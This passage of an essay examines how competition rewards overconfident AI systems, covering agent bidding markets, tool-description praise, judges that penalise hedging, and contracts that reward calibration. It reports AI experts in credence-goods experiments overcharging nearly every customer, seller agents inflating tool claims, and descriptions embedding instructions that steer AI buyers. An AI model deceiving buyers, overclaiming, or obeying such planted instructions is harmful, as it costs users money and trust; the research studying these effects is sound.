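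Suppose three models each succeed 80.6% of the time, and each attempt costs them $0.05. They differ only in the chance they state.

| Stated chance | Bid | Auctions won | Expected profit per task | Expected profit if failures cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | $0.21 | 79% | $0.04 | $0.35 |
| 80.6% | $0.54 | 46% | $0.08 | $0.26 |
| 63.2% | $1.24 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The overconfident model wins most often but earns half as much as the accurate one, because it accepts jobs that pay too little. On a job that pays $0.30, its expected payment is $0.24, but its expected running costs and penalties total $0.44. The accurate model turns that job down. The underconfident model never wins, although it is as capable as the others.

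### Whether the auction charged for failure

The last column shows that the overconfident model earns the most if the formula uses the penalty to set bids but nobody collects it after a failure.

Fradkin and Krishnan don't say whether they subtracted $2 for each failure from the profits they report, but Gemini's reported profit of $0.303 per task is too high for them to have done so. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and failed 19.4% of the tasks. If it failed equally often on the tasks it won, the penalties would have averaged about $0.33 per task. The payments it received can't have averaged much more than $0.40, because the average reserve price was $0.50 and it succeeded 80.6% of the time. That would leave a profit of about $0.07 at most, even before running costs.

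So the penalty raised the bids of models that expected to fail, but apparently they lost nothing from it when they did fail. Gemini's first place shows that overconfidence wins work under this formula, but not that it helps a bidder that must bear a penalty for failing.

Direct competition would make things harder for the accurate model. Suppose the two models bid for the same jobs, the buyer will pay up to $1 per success, and the lower bidder wins but is paid the other's bid. The overconfident model wins every job with its bid of $0.21 and receives $0.54 for each success. Since $0.54 is the true break-even price, the overconfident model breaks even on average, while the accurate model gets no work. If a second overconfident model joins, also bidding $0.21, the winner receives only $0.21 for each success and loses about $0.27 per job. In this example, overconfident bidders lose money only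 when they compete with each other, and the accurate bidder gets no work until they run out of money or revise their estimates.

### Showing models their own record

A developer can give a model its track record, whereas people often can't say how often they have been right. Fradkin and Krishnan repeated the forecasts with a short summary at the top of the prompt, giving the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average predicted chance of passing, and how far it usually underestimated its token use. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5's summary listed a pass rate of 81.5% on the other tasks and an average prediction of 76.6%. For tasks from the same software project, the figures were 85.7% and 68.0%.

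The average stated chance of passing across the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, against an actual pass rate of 79.0%. Expected calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But average auction profit hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, and the gap to a bidder with perfect knowledge shrank only from $0.24 to $0.23.

The summary corrected the models' general level of confidence much more than their judgement of individual tasks. Even with the summary, their forecasts were slightly worse overall than predicting the average pass rate for every task. The profit measure may understate the benefit, because a model that becomes less overconfident wins fewer auctions, and the measure does not credit it for avoiding penalties that were never charged.

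Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models compete for 50 of the tasks in a working system, with a second model taking over if the first one failed. This market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 working alone under the same limits solved 24. When they ran the market again, it solved only 23, compared with 27 when a single model assigned the tasks. The drop was mainly due to Gemini, which bid aggressively and won many tasks that it then failed. With a record to start from, the bidders solved 28. Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, so none of these comparisons is reliable by itself.

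The scoring rule in that system also favoured confident bidders. It multiplied the buyer's gain from a success by the stated chance of success, then subtracted an expected loss from failure. The assumed loss was larger for more confident bidders, but once the stated chance was above 25%, raising it further at the same price always improved a bidder's score.

### Confidence in front of a rival

Models also misjudge their chances against each other. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each debate had three rounds, and each model privately stated its chance of winning after writing each speech. One side has to lose, so accurate estimates would average 50%.

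The models' average stated chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the first round to 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance. Part of the rise may be due to timing, since each model gave its estimate just after writing its speech for the round and before reading its opponent's. But by the last round it had read two of its opponent's speeches, and they hadn't made it less confident.

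| Opponent and information | After first speech | After last speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy of itself, with both sides' estimates public | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| A copy of itself, after being told its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Models stated almost the same confidence in public as in private, which suggests that they misjudged their chances rather than exaggerating to impress an opponent. People make a similar mistake: college debaters in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more. As in MarketBench, telling the models the right average removed most of the overconfidence, but their confidence still drifted upward.

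### What seller agents write

A seller's agent usually describes what it offers, and that description can overclaim even when the agent makes no forecast. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents in a simulated market rewrote the descriptions of real tools from an online store. The vendors' original descriptions had served buyers well. The agents were told only to compete, but under every model tested, their claims grew beyond what the tools could deliver. With one model, the claims went so far beyond the sellers' own evidence that buyers chose by position in the list.

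Current technical standards don't prevent overclaiming. Under Agent2Agent, an open standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities, and its provider can sign the card cryptographically. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a valid signature proves who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its claims are true.

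### How AI buyers respond to praise

Inflated descriptions matter only if they affect what AI buyers choose. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two identical tools, but added a sentence to one tool's description claiming that it was the most effective function for the purpose and that models should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was 7.8 to 1.

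That sentence contains both a boast and an instruction. The boast alone produced ratios of 4.4 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 3.2 to 1 for Qwen, while the instruction alone produced ratios of 3.0 to 1 and 2.0 to 1. Claims about popularity had much less effect. "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" produced a ratio of 1.3 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and made no difference for Qwen.

Since the tools were identical, the buyer lost nothing by believing the boast. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) used newer models and also tested cases where the praised tool was worse. In the main experiments, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini chose between two tools for tasks such as sending email or finding a weather forecast. Adding four kinds of praise with no checkable claims to a tool's description raised its share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. The increases were 35 and 31 points, respectively,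 on types of task that Wang had set aside beforehand.

Checkable information helped a tool no more than praise did. A precise specification, such as the grid resolution of a weather forecast, raised a tool's share about as much as a phrase like "world-class".

Praise misled the models when a tool was inadequate because of a numerical limit, such as a maximum file size that was too small. It raised the rate at which nano chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's rate from 0% to 21%. The worst case was file management, where nano had to compare a 300-megabyte file with limits of 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, and chose the wrong tool 80% of the time. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much the tool was praised. So an AI buyer can resist an inflated description when the mismatch is obvious, and is most vulnerable when it has to do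 some work to notice the mismatch.

In exploratory tests, all five models preferred a sales-heavy description to a neutral one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the sales-heavy one least often, 68% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 most often, 95% of the time. The sales-heavy descriptions were also longer and hinted at extra abilities, so the figures don't isolate the effect of praise.

Wang also explains why sellers would keep praising their tools. For nano, praise multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by about 23. If two tools are otherwise equal and only one seller adds praise, that seller gets about 96% of the business. Adding praise is the better choice whatever the other seller does, unless writing it costs more than 92% of an equal share of the business. If both sellers add it, each gets half the business, as before, and the descriptions are less useful.

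### The price of a claim

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the strength of product claims in money. They showed seven models pairs of similar headphones or coffee machines, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one product, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Unlike the share of buyers who choose a product, this price increase can show how strong a claim is even when nearly every buyer is swayed by it.

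At equal prices, models chose the product with the added claim at least 95% of the time for six of the claims, so all six looked equally effective. Measured by the price increase they could offset, the claims were worth between 1.6% and 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. Some of this may be reasonable, because a product with 10,000 buyers may be better than one with none. But the models could not verify any of the claims, and a seller could make them at no cost.

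### AI judges and stated uncertainty

Developers use AI judges to grade and compare answers. How these judges treat an answer that admits doubt is a closer test of whether AI buyers drive out cautious advisers than evidence about praise.

An early study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), found a strong bias against answers that express uncertainty. The model Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time when comparing them with those of the weaker GPT-3.5. After the experimenters added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to GPT-4o's answers without changing their content, that figure fell to 22.8%.

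In a simpler task, judges marked single answers as right or wrong using a reference answer. Nine human judges were 87.3% accurate on answers without such phrases and 87.0% on answers with them. When GPT-4o marked correct answers from GPT-4, the phrases lowered its accuracy from 92.7% to 73.7%. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on the same answers rose slightly, so even then not every AI judge had the bias.

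Newer models still have it in at least one setting. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in a confident and a cautious style, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six AI reviewers scored each version separately. The table gives percentages of papers for three of them.

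| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

Most of Gemini's reversals probably come from noise, since its scores for a single paper varied a lot between repeated reviews. Claude's preference is much too lopsided to be noise. Yet Claude's scores agreed with those of human reviewers slightly better than human reviewers agreed with each other, so a judge can seem reliable in general and still have this bias.

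Cautious wording lowered scores more than confident wording raised them. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions lower than the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions clearly higher. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, all three reviewers in the table gave lower scores. However, the cautious versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, which is more than most researchers would write. A heavily hedged paper also arguably claims less, even if it reports the same results.

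The bias reaches training through reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that all scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. The models' accuracy at picking right answers over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

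Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it. The corrected models judged roughly as a buyer would want, preferring direct answers on questions they would have judged correctly anyway and hedged answers on questions they would have got wrong.

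A judge can have good reason to mark down doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered questions without being asked to state their confidence, and 64.0% of the hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. A buyer who knew nothing else would do better to pick the unhedged answer. But the signal is weak, because 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. A judge that relies on it will also teach advisers to stop hedging, which removes the signal.

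How a developer prompts a judge also makes a large difference. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two answers sound more assertive shifted verdicts toward it by 8 to 14 percentage points under one prompting method and by at most 2 under another. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that, even without special prompts, the AI judges of 2026 had almost stopped favouring answers because of their position, which was once their best-known flaw. Appeals to authority, emotional tone and length still swayed them.

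### What AI buyers can do that people can't

People tend to check confident advisers least, but a developer can program an AI buyer to check every seller the same way, look up each seller's record before every purchase, and scale down claims that rest on little evidence. The developer can also tell it to discount sales talk, though this is harder than it sounds.

Wang tried several of these remedies. A warning in the prompt that some tools came from commercial partners clearly affected only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the sales-heavy tool 12 points less often. The warning didn't tell the models to ignore praise, so a more explicit one might work better. A "Sponsored" label lowered the tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. Star ratings, the closest of these remedies to a record, lowered it in all five, by 13 to 42 points.

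Changing what the buyer reads worked even better. When Wang put each tool's abilities and limits into separate labelled fields and removed the sales text, nano chose the adequate tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. The gain came mostly from reducing the influence of the praise, since nano was right 84% of the time when it compared the limits in ordinary prose with no praise nearby. Whoever runs the marketplace still has to check that the numbers in the fields are true, and Wang didn't test that step.

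AI buyers are also vulnerable in a way that a crowd of human shoppers is not, because many of them run on the same few models. A sentence that sways one copy of a model will probably sway the others, and a seller can test thousands of sentences on a copy before publishing one.

Because sellers can adapt, a buyer's accuracy on today's listings may also be a poor guide to how well it will do later. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulated a market in which two sellers set their prices and chose how complicated to make their fee descriptions. An AI buyer with a calculator picked the best available offer 84% of the time, while one that received verified total prices did so 69% of the time. Ning then worked out which prices and descriptions would be profitable for sellers facing each buyer. In the worst case, consumers gained 33 units of value with the calculator and 53 with the verified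 totals.

A buyer can make fewer mistakes overall and still make the ones that profit sellers most. The ranking in Ning's simulation is uncertain because it sometimes reversed when Ning recalculated the results with different samples of the scenarios. The experiment also tested complicated prices, not confident claims. But a seller that can learn which fee descriptions confuse an AI buyer can use the same method to learn which claims persuade it.

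## When repeat custom and reputation punish overclaiming

An inflated claim can win a first sale, but a buyer who finds out it was false can go elsewhere next time. Most of the theory of competing advisers covers only a single choice, so it leaves out this risk. The risk of losing repeat custom deters overclaiming more when future profits are larger and buyers notice errors more often.

### What a seller loses with a customer

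Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market in which sellers buy answers from large AI models and resell them. Each seller chooses an AI model and posts a price, both of which customers can see. The seller then decides how thoroughly to check its answers, which customers can't see. Customers who receive a false answer notice it and leave for good, while the others return in the next period. A seller that passes on unchecked answers as if they were reliable is overclaiming, so the paper's model shows when the fear of losing customers is enough to prevent this.

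Checking reduces the chance of a false answer from the model's own error rate h₀ to

h = h₀ × exp(−βe)

where e is the seller's effort and β is how well checking works. A seller will make that effort only if

cost of checking ≤ δ × (h₀ − h) × value of the customer's future business

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the next period's income counts today. If δ is zero, the right-hand side is zero and nobody checks. Sellers then compete only on price and choice of model.

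Future business is worth something to a seller only if it is profitable, so the price has to stay above cost. In Iyidogan and Ozkes' equilibrium, competition pushes the price down to the lowest level at which a seller still gains by checking. A seller that charged less would have too little future profit to lose, so customers would expect it to skip the checks.

In their numerical example, a low-stakes customer gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from a false one. A high-stakes customer gains 3 and loses 10. The cheap model costs 0.05 per answer and is wrong 20% of the time, while the better one costs 0.30 and is wrong 13% of the time. Checking costs e²/8, β is 0.7 and δ is 0.95. Solving the equations for different mixes of customers gives these results:

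| High-stakes customers | Model used | Checking effort | False answers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cheap | 1.10 | 9.3% | 0.41 |
| 25% | Cheap | 1.41 | 7.5% | 0.55 |
| 30% | Better | 1.05 | 6.2% | 0.67 |
| 50% | Better | 1.35 | 5.1% | 0.82 |

In the first row, checking costs the seller 0.15 and cuts the chance of losing the customer by 10.7 percentage points. Checking is worthwhile if the customer's future business is worth at least 1.48. At a price of 0.41, the seller's profit of about 0.20 per period adds up to 1.48.

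Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that effort rises with the share of high-stakes customers, as the table shows for each model. Sellers switch to the better model when that share passes about 26%. Effort drops at that point because a better model needs less checking, but false answers keep getting rarer. The theory therefore predicts more reliable and more expensive AI services in fields such as law and medicine.

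Low-stakes customers limit how far this goes. With the cheap model, effort stops rising at about 1.97, where the price is 0.87 and takes up nearly all of a low-stakes customer's benefit. (The paper reports an error rate below 2% at this point, but its formula gives about 5%.) High-stakes customers might pay for more checking, but in the paper's model everyone gets the same contract. Sellers also can't abstain or express doubt, so the paper shows how repeat custom can reduce false answers, but not whether it rewards sellers who honestly report 70% confidence.

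### When customers miss errors

The threat of leaving is weaker if customers overlook some false answers. In the first row of the table, if customers notice only half of the false answers, the seller needs a price of 0.48 instead of 0.41 to make the same checking worthwhile, because each customer has to be worth more to it. If customers notice one false answer in ten, the price has to be 1.07. A low-stakes customer gains only 0.77 on average from answers of this quality, so won't pay that. If customers never notice, no price makes checking worthwhile.

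Credence goods are close to this last case. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that customers of such experts still worry after paying the bill that they may have paid for work the expert never did or work they didn't need.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tests how AI experts behave in such a market. Four experts compete for four consumers, each of whom has a big or a small problem with equal probability and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, and a consumer who hires nobody gets 1.6. Experts first post a price for each treatment, then diagnose the problem perfectly and choose which treatment to give and which price to charge. An expert can therefore claim more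 work than it did by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

The AI expert was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model instructed to maximise the earnings of the human it represented. It always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Human experts overcharged in only 15% to 20% of their decisions, although about 30% of these experts planned to cheat at least one consumer. The consumers in the table were all people recruited online, and each market lasted one round.

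| Expert | Consumers who hired one | Total earnings of four consumers | Total earnings of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| AI with instructions only | 44% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| AI shown data from AI markets | 50% | −0.8 | 10.0 |
| AI shown data from human markets | 47% | −0.3 | 9.3 |

A group of four consumers would have earned 6.4 in total if none had hired an expert. Consumers trusted the AI experts less than human ones, but those who hired an AI lost enough to bring the group's total well below 6.4. The AI that saw human data raised its higher price from 5 to 7 without losing customers. When the rules required experts to solve every problem, about 78% of consumers hired one, whether the experts were human or AI.

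Part of the difference arises because Erlei told the AI to maximise earnings and gave the human experts no such instruction. In a further experiment with 610 consumers, human experts could let the AI act for them and choose its goal. When consumers couldn't see the goal, 53% of them picked an AI told to maximise the expert's earnings, probably because it set lower prices. When they could see it, only 11% did, and 58% picked an AI told to maximise the two sides' combined earnings. Competition favoured the honest systems once buyers could see their goals. But the experimenters guaranteed that the stated goals were true, and a real company's statement about its system's goals may come with no such guarantee.

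### Customers who judge by anecdotes

Customers may also learn the wrong lesson from outcomes they can see. In *The market for quacks* (Spiegler, 2006), patients recover with the same probability whether or not they buy a quack's treatment. Rational patients would buy nothing, but Spiegler's patients rely on anecdotes, which is enough to sustain the market.

A simple version shows the effect of competition. Suppose 10% of patients recover whatever they do, and recovery is worth 1. Each patient hears one story about each quack's treatment and one about going untreated, and assumes each option would turn out the same way for them. A patient who hears that the untreated person recovered buys nothing. Otherwise, the patient goes to the cheapest quack with a success story, if there is one. The quacks set their prices knowing all this.

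| Number of quacks | Patients who buy | Average price paid | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 59% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 79% | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 90% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With more quacks, a patient is more likely to hear at least one success story, so more patients buy. Price competition eventually makes the treatment nearly free, and the average loss falls again. Spiegler likewise found that patients' losses don't consistently rise or fall as the number of quacks grows. Competition lowers the price of a worthless product but doesn't drive it off the market. Someone who picks an AI system because a friend got one brilliant answer from it is reasoning much like these patients.

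Even direct experience with experts may not be enough to drive out the incompetent ones. In *Patients Trust and Quality Physicians* (McGuire, 1983), patients learn about their own doctors through treatment and come to trust those who served them well, but too many incompetent doctors stay in practice. McGuire also found that competent doctors may oppose giving patients other ways to judge quality. If AI markets work similarly, buyers can't assume that the most accurate sellers will push for public records of every seller's errors.

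### Credit ratings and stock analysts

Financial advisers have faced these incentives for decades, and competition seems to have affected two groups of them in opposite ways.

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a company is to default on its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two established agencies responded between 1995 and 2006.

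Their ratings became more favourable where Fitch had a larger share. When that share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, ratings were on average 0.19 steps higher, as if about one company in five had moved up a step, for instance from A− to A. The estimate fell to about one company in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its finances. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

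The ratings also became less informative. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer "investment grade", but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. This change is much larger than the one in average ratings, and it matters more to an investor who uses ratings to avoid defaults.

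Fitch didn't expand at random, so something else about those industries could have raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn addressed this in several ways, such as predicting Fitch's later share from its position in 1995, and still concluded that competition had probably lowered quality. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. A study of government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after another rival, DBRS, did. The harm from competition is therefore plausible but disputed, and it may depend on who the new competitor is.

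One way competition could cause such harm is by letting customers shop around. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), the company selling an investment sees a proposed rating before paying for it, and can refuse to buy an unfavourable one. Suppose honest agencies judge investments correctly 80% of the time. A bad investment then has a 20% chance of a good rating from a single agency, but a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two independent agencies. If the seller publishes only the good rating, the optimizer's curse applies again, and investors who take ratings at face value will buy too much.

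The agencies in this model can also inflate ratings deliberately, and they do so when the fee is larger than the future business they expect to lose if investors catch them. That business is probably worth less to an agency that shares the market, so competition can weaken this deterrent.

Becker and Milbourn think this second mechanism explains their results better. S&P and Moody's rate nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the company pays, so companies can't easily hide a bad rating that either agency gives them. Shopping around for ratings is more likely with complex products such as bundles of mortgages, where the seller can withhold the data an agency needs. The explanation also matches Iyidogan and Ozkes' model, in which a seller without a profit to protect has no reason to check its answers.

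Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, but they also have a reason to please those companies, which may give business to the analysts' employers. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) uses 15 mergers of brokerage firms between 1980 and 2005 to measure the effect of competition. When both firms had an analyst covering the same stock, the merged firm usually kept only one. These stocks therefore lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to their prospects, which makes the mergers a cleaner test than Fitch's growth. The mergers affected 948 stocks, which Hong and Kacperczyk compared with similar stocks that the two firms didn't both cover.

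The affected stocks lost one analyst on average, and the remaining forecasts became more optimistic. This optimism bias is the amount by which forecast earnings per share exceed actual earnings per share, as a percentage of the share price.

| Analysts covering the stock before the merger | Increase in average bias |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.78 points |
| 6 to 20 | 0.17 points |
| More than 20 | 0.03 points (not significant) |
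| All stocks | 0.13 points |

On a $100 share, the average forecast was already about $2.70 too high, and losing one analyst added 13 cents. Where five or fewer analysts covered the stock, losing one added 78 cents. The 13-cent estimate is only weakly significant. Hong and Kacperczyk found nearly the same increase among analysts at firms that hadn't merged, so the merged firms can't have caused it just by keeping their more optimistic analysts.

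A company that wants to suppress bad news has to influence every analyst who covers it, which gets harder as their number grows. Hong and Kacperczyk give the example of Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, and others followed with negative reports. Whitney became famous because so few had given that warning before. A lone dissenter can therefore gain a great deal if the warning soon proves correct.

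Becker and Milbourn offer two reasons why analysts might differ from rating agencies. First, a rated company pays the agency and prefers a high rating, while the investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly and want them to be accurate. Second, analysts' errors show sooner, because analysts make short-term predictions, while agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature. The two professions differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each reason matters.

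A theoretical model by Wang and Xu (2015) also supports the importance of who pays. In it, more competition makes ratings less accurate when the rated company pays, but all agencies report truthfully when a third party pays. Fong, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Do Security Analysts Discipline Credit Rating Agencies?*, found that a company's credit ratings became more optimistic when it lost stock analysts, which suggests that stock analysts, and not only rival agencies, can help keep ratings honest.

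People who pay for their own AI subscription are roughly like investors who choose their own analysts. They want accurate answers and can cancel if they don't get them. A customer using a chatbot on an insurer's website is closer to an investor reading a credit rating, because the insurer chose the system and pays for it. If the chatbot wrongly assures the customer that a policy covers flood damage, the insurer makes a sale, and the customer may not discover the error until there is a flood.

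### Whether AI buyers leave after errors

Repeat custom disciplines sellers only if buyers actually leave. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this in 16-round markets where experts sold to buyers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every role. In some markets, buyers could recognise each expert from round to round and had a record of their own past choices and earnings. In others, the experts were anonymous.

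Buyers could often tell that they had been cheated. The expensive treatment always works, so an unsolved problem proves that the expert used the cheap one. The table compares the results with those of human players in an earlier experiment, *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). The last column is calculated from the published prices and cheating rates, assuming that half of all problems are big.

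| Players | Could buyers recognise experts? | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Buyers who hired an expert | Expected gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 73% | 73% | 1.0 |
| People | Yes | 64% | 85% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | No | 99.8% | 77% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | Yes | 87% | 88% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.1, experts told to maximise own earnings | No | 100% | 67% | 1.1 |
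| GPT-5.1, experts told to maximise own earnings | Yes | 100% | 78% | 0.9 |

Staying out was worth 1.6, so hiring was a bad deal in every row. Recognising experts made both people and AI systems more willing to hire, but it reduced cheating only modestly, and not at all among the AI experts told to maximise their earnings. The AI buyers seem to have looked mainly at prices. Once prices had fallen far enough, nearly all of them hired someone in every round, and they crowded around the cheapest sellers. An AI expert with any customers served about three of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 in the human markets. (Erlei and Meub also report buyers' actual earnings, but these seem to depend heavily on how many big problems the buyers happened to draw.)

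The experiment used one model, 15 markets per condition and a known last round, in which an expert has nothing to lose by cheating. According to game theory, this also removes the reason for honesty in the round before, and so on back to the first. Open-ended relationships might deter cheating better. Still, a developer who wants an AI buyer to punish cheating probably has to tell it to, since GPT-5.1 kept hiring despite having proof of cheating in its own records.

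Human users may behave differently. In laboratory studies, people trusted confident advisers less after researchers showed them the advisers' mistakes. Outside the laboratory, how soon people discover a mistake depends on the task. A programmer whose code fails a test learns of the error within seconds, while someone who follows wrong tax advice may not learn of it for a year, or ever. The developers who complained about GPT-6.2 Astra noticed errors within hours of its release, but switching to another system is much harder than complaining.

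Being careful is much less profitable when customers discover errors slowly or miss many of them. Suppose two sellers make the same profit on each answer, but one gives false answers 5% of the time and the other 10%. Customers leave after the first error they notice, and δ is again 0.95. If customers notice every error, each customer is worth 49% more to the careful seller. If they notice only one error in ten, each customer is worth only 9% more, and a careful seller that spends more than this extra value on checking earns less than its rival.

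## Contracts, liability and public records that reward calibration

Repeat business does little to reward careful sellers when customers miss most errors. A contract can charge the seller for errors directly, as long as both sides agree in advance how to judge whether the work succeeded.

### Pay tied to outcomes

Suppose a company offers an AI system one task at a time. The system can decline for free. If it accepts, it earns $10 for a success and owes $30 for a failure. With a chance p of success, accepting earns on average

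10p − 30 × (1 − p) = 40p − 30

dollars, which is above zero only when p is greater than 75%. A system with a 70% chance expects to lose $2, and one with a 90% chance expects to gain $6. A benchmark with a 75% confidence target uses the same arithmetic, but here the seller loses money instead of points.

The company doesn't have to ask how sure the system is, because by accepting the task the system claims to be at least 75% sure. The company can learn more by offering several contracts and letting the system choose.

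| Contract | Pay for success | Charge for failure | Best choice if the chance of success is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (decline) | $0 | $0 | Below 50% |
| Low stakes | $4 | $4 | 50% to 75% |
| Medium stakes | $6 | $10 | 75% to 90% |
| High stakes | $7 | $19 | Above 90% |

A system that believes it has an 80% chance of success expects $2.40 from the low-stakes contract, $2.80 from the medium one and $1.80 from the high one. It expects to earn the most from the contract that matches its belief, so the menu works like a proper scoring rule that accepts only rounded probabilities.

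These incentives depend on who decides what counts as success. Suppose that, under the original $10 and $30 terms, the buyer misjudges a tenth of the good work and a tenth of the bad. A system then needs an 81% chance of success to break even, and honest sellers will turn down some work they should accept. If the seller judges the work instead and passes half of its own failures as successes, the threshold drops to 50%.

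Sellers who can't pay the full $30 have too little to lose. If a small company would go bankrupt after paying $5, it gains by accepting any task with more than a one-in-three chance of success. The buyer can ask for a deposit, though this also shuts out honest sellers who are short of cash. An insurer could cover the $30 instead, but it would have to base each seller's premium on that seller's record. If it charged every seller the same premium, sellers would again have no reason to decline doubtful tasks.

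Buyers can also cause failures, by accident or on purpose. If a success is worth $25 to the buyer, the buyer gains $15 after paying the seller. A harmless failure brings the buyer $30, so the buyer would gain more by supplying a faulty file. Paying the penalty into a separate fund removes this incentive but leaves buyers without compensation for real losses. Limiting compensation to the harm the buyer can prove is a compromise, but it leads to more disputes.

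### What one AI vendor guarantees

Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges for its AI agent Fin by results. My AskAI's *Intercom Fin AI* (2026) gives the price as $0.99 per "resolution", roughly a conversation that Fin settles without human help. In Stripe's interview *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's O'Reilly said that the company now carries much of the risk, since it earns less if Fin performs worse than expected. Customers find their costs harder to predict under this pricing.

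But when a conversation fails, Intercom loses only the fee and the cost of running the model. If running Fin cost 10 cents per conversation, an attempt would be profitable whenever the chance of a resolution was above about 10%. Paying per success therefore resembles ordinary benchmark grading. It gives Intercom a strong reason to make Fin more capable, but much less reason to make it hand doubtful cases to a person.

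The definition of success is also open to dispute. My AskAI, a vendor, points out that Intercom sets the criteria for what counts as a resolution. If those criteria count a customer who gives up and leaves as resolved, Intercom could earn the same fee for a confident wrong answer as for a right one.

Intercom also guarantees Fin's performance, and will pay $1 million to a customer in its success programme if Fin resolves less than 65% of conversations (Faughnan, *What is the Fin Guarantee?*). To qualify, the customer must have more than 250,000 conversations a month, be in North America or Europe, and meet some other conditions. Intercom has reported an average resolution rate of 67% across customers. At that rate and the list price, a customer of the minimum size would pay about $166,000 a month, so the guarantee is worth about six months' fees.

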